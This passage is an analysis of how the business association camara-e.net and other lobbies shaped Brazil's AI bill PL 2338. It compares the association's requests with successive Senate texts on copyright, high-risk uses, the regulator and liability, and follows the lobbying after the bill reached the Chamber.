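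But Gomes clearly expected generative AI to remain legal. His text required identifiers in synthetic content and included a section of duties for developers of generative and general-purpose models. These rules would have been pointless if the models were illegal. If the association meant Article 13, it was describing a drafting flaw as a ban.

### Copyright in December 2024

Camara-e.net also signed a joint note on copyright, Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), on 3 December 2024, two days before the CTIA's vote. Nine of the note's 22 signatories represent agriculture and its suppliers, including garlic growers. The signatories warned that fewer new AI tools would make Brazilian farming less competitive.

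The signatories objected to the latest draft's requirements to pay for content used to train commercial AI and to disclose the training data. They said these requirements would make training commercial models in Brazil unviable and leave the country with tools that represented its language and conditions poorly. They asked senators to remove the copyright rules and debate them separately. Failing that, they wanted the law to declare AI training legal while letting rights holders opt out.

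The signatories said that Singapore and Japan broadly allow AI training, and that the EU allows it unless rights holders object by technical means. The EU does have this opt-out, but they did not mention that its AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary reveals less than disclosing the datasets would, and requiring one could have served as a compromise.

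The note is also hard to reconcile with the open letter of eight months earlier. In April, the association and its allies told Congress that existing copyright law dealt properly with AI, that training had to comply with it, and that companies could settle payment by contract. In December, they asked for a new rule making training legal without the rights holder's prior permission. They could prefer negotiated payments to compulsory ones without contradicting themselves, but asking for a new rule suggests they doubted that existing law protected AI developers enough.

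### Who spoke for the industry in Congress?

Luna's July 2021 speech is Camara-e.net's only confirmed one at a Senate debate on AI. Gomes, already rapporteur of PL 872/2021, had requested the session. Four of the 12 invited speakers came from business associations, and Luna spoke last.

Camara-e.net is not confirmed to have appeared before the CTIA, but groups with similar views took part in the 2024 debates. The guest list for a session on 11 June, published by Senado Federal (2024), included ABES's director of government relations and Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil. A committee agenda from 1 July, also published by Senado Federal (2024), lists confirmed speakers from the national industry confederation and from Abria, an AI association that had signed the April letter. Camara-e.net was absent from the September hearing on self-regulation, although it had recommended that approach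 to the jurists.

In his June opinion, Gomes thanked about 30 organisations by name for their help with the text. They included the Conselho Digital, Brasscom and Abria, as well as digital rights groups, but not camara-e.net. He ended the list with "among other entities", so the omission does not mean that he ignored the association's papers.

Rights groups also complained about access. Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) reports that civil society organisations found the CTIA's procedures opaque, and criticises the committee's work as unrepresentative.

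It is unclear what the association has asked of the Chamber since the bill arrived there in 2025. It supported Canziani's 2021 text, and she opened a hearing on PL 2338 as chair of the special committee on 16 September 2025. Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) summarised the hearing for the committee in *Informação Técnica*. But Canziani is not the rapporteur, so her earlier support for a law of principles is only a limited guide to what the Chamber will propose.

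## What changed in PL 2338, and did camara-e.net cause it?

PL 2338 became easier on companies in several ways before the Senate passed it, and harder on them in others, above all copyright. Camara-e.net had asked for most of the changes that helped companies, but so had dozens of other groups, some with much more influence in Congress.

Three tests help to judge how much the association contributed to a change. The first is whether the new wording matches what it asked for. The second is whether the change came after the request, with no event in between that explains it better. The third is whether others with more influence wanted the same thing, in which case the Senate might well have made the change anyway.

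A match in wording proves little by itself. For example, the bill's limits on fines match the association's proposal for PL 2630, but Brazil's data protection law already had the same limits and was a much closer model for the drafters.

The Senate's files may contain better evidence. Gomes's office took comments on his April 2024 draft for two weeks and received more than 2,000 pages. The Senate had still not published them on 17 May, according to *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024), a request for their release by the research institute ITS. Some groups, including the consumer institute Idec (2024), published their own comments. If camara-e.net sent comments, they could show whether it asked for specific clauses that its public papers don't mention.

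### The texts compared

The table compares the association's main requests with the bill that Pacheco filed and the text that Gomes took through the Senate.

| The association's request | 2023 bill | Gomes's drafts and the Senate text of 10 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed list of high-risk uses (for platforms, this mattered most for recommendation and moderation) | Platform systems not on the list (Article 17) | Recommendation on the list in June and November 2024 (Article 14); off it in the final text |
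| No central AI regulator | One central authority makes rules and imposes penalties (Articles 32, 33 and 36) | The ANPD coordinates the SIA; sector agencies keep the main role (from Article 45) |
| Agencies, not the law, decide which uses are risky | Initial assessment of every system (Article 13); impact assessment of high-risk ones (Article 22) | June: agencies may waive the initial assessment (Article 12). Final text: voluntary for most systems (Article 12); impact assessment stays for high-risk ones (Article 25) |
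| Keep existing liability law | Liability without fault for high-risk systems; presumed fault for the rest (Article 27) | Consumer and civil codes apply, with help for victims on proof (Articles 35 to 37) |
| No copyright rules in the bill, or a right to train AI with an opt-out | Exception for research, journalism, museums, archives and libraries; no payment rule (Article 42) | Duties to disclose and pay for protected content (Articles 62 to 66) |
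| Impact analysis before the vote | Required only for later regulations and changes to the risk list (Articles 18 and 35) | No analysis recorded before the vote |

Gomes made these changes over several drafts. By 4 July 2024 he had adopted 21 amendments in full and 20 in part, and he adopted many more in the week before the committee's vote. The change that mattered most to social media companies also came that week.

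### Platform systems and the high-risk list

The 2023 bill listed 14 high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control, but none specific to social media. By June 2024, Gomes had added the large-scale, automated recommendation of content to keep users engaged to the list (Article 14). Companies would have had to treat their feeds as high-risk systems, with extra duties to manage data and prevent discriminatory bias.

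The 28 November draft still contained the rule, as item VIII of Article 14. On 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) backed that draft and warned that industry was trying to delete the item. The organisation defended the rule as a response to recommendation systems that hold people's attention in ways that can harm them.

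Two days later, the high-risk list no longer included systems that curate, spread, recommend and automatically distribute content. Gomes had accepted an amendment from Senator Marcos Rogério to remove them, according to Núcleo Jornalismo's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024). Article 77 of the Senate text now leaves the use of AI to moderate or recommend content to a separate law.

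The Senado Federal record dates the change quite closely. Marcos Rogério filed six amendments on 2 December. Gomes presented a new version of his text on 3 December, but the committee postponed its meeting. On 5 December he presented another, which the committee approved the same day. The lists of adopted amendments in those two versions differ only by amendment 157, one of Marcos Rogério's. The record doesn't include the amendment's wording, but it is very probably the one that Núcleo describes.

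Marcos Rogério, who belongs to the opposition and to the same party as Gomes, had asked the committee in July to postpone the debate and the vote. Opposition senators feared that the bill would lead to censorship through the way platforms moderate and recommend posts, and Núcleo reports that technology lobbying amplified this fear. Much of the argument was about "information integrity", a principle in the bill that the federal government insisted on keeping. Opponents got references to freedom of expression added beside it.

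Reporters Without Borders blamed the exclusion of platform systems on "pressure from technology companies and far-right parties". It had opposed the exclusion, so it was not a neutral observer, but its account fits the dates. People in the Senate told Núcleo it was common knowledge that technology companies were drafting amendments for senators, but none of them linked a company to amendment 157. Núcleo asked for the list of visitors to the Senate on 3 to 5 December, and the Senate refused, citing the data protection law.

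The EU's AI Act has no equivalent item, which was a reasonable argument for taking it out. But the EU regulates recommendation systems through another law, the Digital Services Act. Lira had shelved Brazil's nearest equivalent, PL 2630, earlier that year, so in practice, leaving recommendation systems to a separate law meant they would stay unregulated for the time being.

The evidence that Camara-e.net caused this change is weak on all three tests. The association opposed fixed risk categories in general, but it did not ask for the deletion of this item in any of its known papers. The timing also fits poorly, since it criticised the bill in June and the item was still there in late November. The joint note it signed on 3 December was about copyright. Marcos Rogério's amendment, by contrast, succeeded within three days.

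Others also had stronger motives or better access than Camara-e.net. The companies behind YouTube, X, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram had the most to gain, and opposition senators could vote on the bill. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists Felipe França, director of the Conselho Digital, as a confirmed speaker at a July hearing on risk categories. Camara-e.net may still have helped in private, since Núcleo found that technology companies worked through associations, law firms and lobby groups more on this bill than on PL 2630, but that finding could apply to many organisations.

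The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) was probably the strongest business lobby on the bill as a whole, but its lobbying does not obviously explain this change. According to Núcleo, CNI mainly wanted to limit oversight to risks named explicitly in the law. Gomes rejected that proposal.

### The regulator, risk assessment and liability

There is a stronger case that the association had some influence over the choice of regulator. Under Senado Federal's text of the 2023 bill, the executive would have named one authority to make rules, inspect companies and punish them across the economy. Sector agencies would have coordinated with it. The Senate replaced this with the SIA, which brings together state agencies, self-regulation bodies and experts under the ANPD's supervision, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The agencies keep the main role in their own sectors. The SIA has full powers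 only where no sector regulator exists, according to the bill's text, quoted by Brasil de Fato.

This is fairly close to the April 2024 open letter, *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório da Inteligência*. Its signatories wanted existing agencies in charge, coordinated by an existing institution. The ANPD is one, and the letter named it among the competent regulators. Choosing the ANPD also addressed the association's complaint in June that the draft didn't settle who would regulate. But the signatories lost on one important point. They had opposed any coordinator that could write rules and impose penalties, and the ANPD can do both where no other agency is responsible.

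The wording and timing of the changes are therefore partly consistent with camara-e.net's influence. But the letter had 36 signatories, some from industries that already answer to expert agencies. People outside these industries made similar arguments. For example, the lawyers' institute IAB, which is unrelated to the advertising body IAB Brasil, thought the law should regulate uses of AI through general principles. Camara-e.net was one of many groups involved, and it is hard to see how the outcome would have been different without it.

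The lighter rules on risk assessment match what camara-e.net wanted less closely. The 2023 bill required developers to assess every system before it reached the market. The final text makes this assessment voluntary for most systems and compulsory only for generative and general-purpose ones. This change saves work for ordinary businesses, but the bill still puts the list of high-risk uses in the law, which the association had opposed since 2022.

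Business groups also disagreed about who should decide what counts as risky. The CNI and technology companies wanted a closed list of risky uses. Camara-e.net had asked for agencies to decide case by case, which is closer to the government's position that regulators should be able to add new uses. The industry ministry, MDIC, put more emphasis on legal certainty and met the CNI to discuss the bill. It later said that the CNI's proposals "were not fully accepted" and that the meeting had changed nothing, but Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil thought the CNI had significant influence on the bill. Both can be true, because a powerful lobby can lose one proposal and still shape the rest of the text. If the bill did concede anything to business on risk, the CNI is more likely than camara-e.net to have caused it.

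The final text comes closest to the association's wishes on liability. The 2023 bill would have made companies pay for harm from high-risk systems even if they were not at fault. For other systems, courts would have presumed that the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise. The final text instead leaves liability to the consumer and civil codes, but judges must shift the burden of proof when victims would find it too hard to show what went wrong.

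Camara-e.net had asked for existing law to apply in 2022, and the Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial, which it had joined, criticised the strict liability regime in November 2023. The change came later, so the first two tests are largely satisfied. But the coalition had about a dozen other members, and the April letter also relied on existing liability rules, so the association alone gets little credit under the third test. The practical gain is also smaller than it seems, because existing Brazilian law already imposes liability without fault on suppliers to consumers and on some dangerous activities. The association did not get its other proposal, which would have reserved heavier restrictions for people who intend to harm society.

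On procedure, the association failed to get an impact analysis. The Senate's record from July to December 2024 lists hearings, drafts and amendments, but no study of the bill's likely costs. The coalition did get more time. In November 2023 it asked for the committee's work to be extended, and the committee voted 13 months later, though much of that delay came from Marcos Rogério's requests to postpone and the long dispute between the government and companies. On the day of the final vote, party leaders requested another debate, but the Senate passed the bill anyway.

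### The defeat on copyright

The association lost most clearly on copyright, where it faced an organised group with its own access to Gomes. On 8 April 2024, two days before business groups presented their open letter, organisations from music, film and television, publishing, drama and journalism wrote to senators asking for rules to protect creators and performers. Pro-Música Brasil (2024), the record industry's association, published the letter, which the IAB and the bar association's copyright commission also supported.

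Gomes accepted the group's suggestions, according to a later article by Pro-Música Brasil (2024). That account comes from the winning side, but the final text supports it. Articles 62 to 66 cover the use of protected works in AI training, including disclosure and payment. By the same three tests, the creative sector would get far more credit for these articles than camara-e.net gets for any of the changes it wanted.

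In a note that Brasscom published on 3 December, business groups including camara-e.net made a late attempt to have the section removed, arguing among other things that AI could bring rights holders new sources of income. Data Privacy Brasil defended the section the same day, saying its articles protected the personal rights of people whose work goes into AI systems.

The campaign against the section failed in committee and again on the floor. Several senators proposed amendments that would have let companies train models on online content without paying, and Núcleo reports that Pacheco rejected them all. A group of well-known artists followed the vote in the Senate. Brasil de Fato quoted one person who said many digital artists were losing work to AI and called the text a minimum that the Chamber should add to.

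Their presence in the chamber may have made it harder for senators to remove the section that day, but the creative sector's earlier lobbying mattered more. The sector had asked for specific provisions before Gomes published his April draft, and media companies had a direct financial interest in keeping them. When camara-e.net signed its note, it was trying to remove something Gomes had already granted to others.

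### Lobbying in the Chamber

After the bill reached the Chamber, companies and their allies tried again to change the parts they had lost on. Aos Fatos made the best attempt to measure this lobbying. Its reporters compiled the names of government-relations staff at six technology companies and requested records of their visits to Congress. They sorted the Chamber's records by date, company and destination, and compared them with what deputies said in hearings and elsewhere. They counted at least 83 visits by company employees but did not count visits by camara-e.net's staff.

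Aos Fatos concluded that members of the AI committee acted in favour of big technology companies after receiving their representatives. Adriana Ventura, the committee's vice-chair, argued on 30 September for fewer restrictions on AI in public security and received OpenAI's chief economist the same day. In July, an OpenAI lobbyist had visited her office on the day she requested a list of experts for the hearings. One of those experts, Juliano Maranhão of the Lawgorithm institute, later questioned whether training AI on protected works breaks copyright law. Lawgorithm had signed the April 2024 letter with camara-e.net.

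Ventura did not answer the reporters' questions. Vitor Lippi, who had met an OpenAI representative, said his position came from years of study. He suggested that Congress could deal with copyright in a separate law or find a balance within the bill. Jadyel Alencar accepted suggestions from Google and Meta on a different bill, about children online. He said that he talks to everyone and that his later amendments on data centres did not follow the companies' interests.

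Neither these replies nor the visits establish whether the lobbying influenced deputies. A deputy who already wants light rules is more likely to welcome an AI company, and the company has good reason to visit an ally before a debate. The difference in access is easier to establish. A civil society representative told Aos Fatos that groups like theirs could afford a single trip to Brasília, while company lobbyists were there every week.

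Ribeiro, the rapporteur, also had contact with the companies. He joined Canziani and Ventura on a trip to the United States, where they met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Canziani said the Parliamentary Front for the Free Market paid for the travel. Ribeiro declared the trip an official mission and published a report on the meetings. IBM sought a looser risk classification at a September hearing.

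Some of the association's old allies have focused on copyright. In a presentation published with the hearing documents by Câmara dos Deputados, the Instituto Millenium, which had signed the November 2023 coalition letter, proposed that developers should disclose only the database they used. It also proposed that companies should have the same freedom to mine protected works as the organisations exempted by Article 63. In July 2026, the lawyers' institute IAB's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026) examined the possible removal of the whole copyright section. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), sent to the committee in September 2025, made proposals on high-risk systems and impact assessment, among other subjects.

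The government's companion bill could also change the regulator again. The text quoted by IAB (2026) would let a presidential advisory body approve AI guidelines for the ANPD and sector agencies to carry out. That body could also require them to consider updating the list of high-risk uses. Agencies would keep their powers, but with more central direction than camara-e.net has wanted.

No Chamber redraft is public yet, so there is nothing to compare with the Senate text. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other bills attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Even if the Chamber deletes the copyright section, the Senate could restore it. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that experts and government representatives at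 a Senate debate in August called for a law that protects journalism and copyright without blocking innovation.
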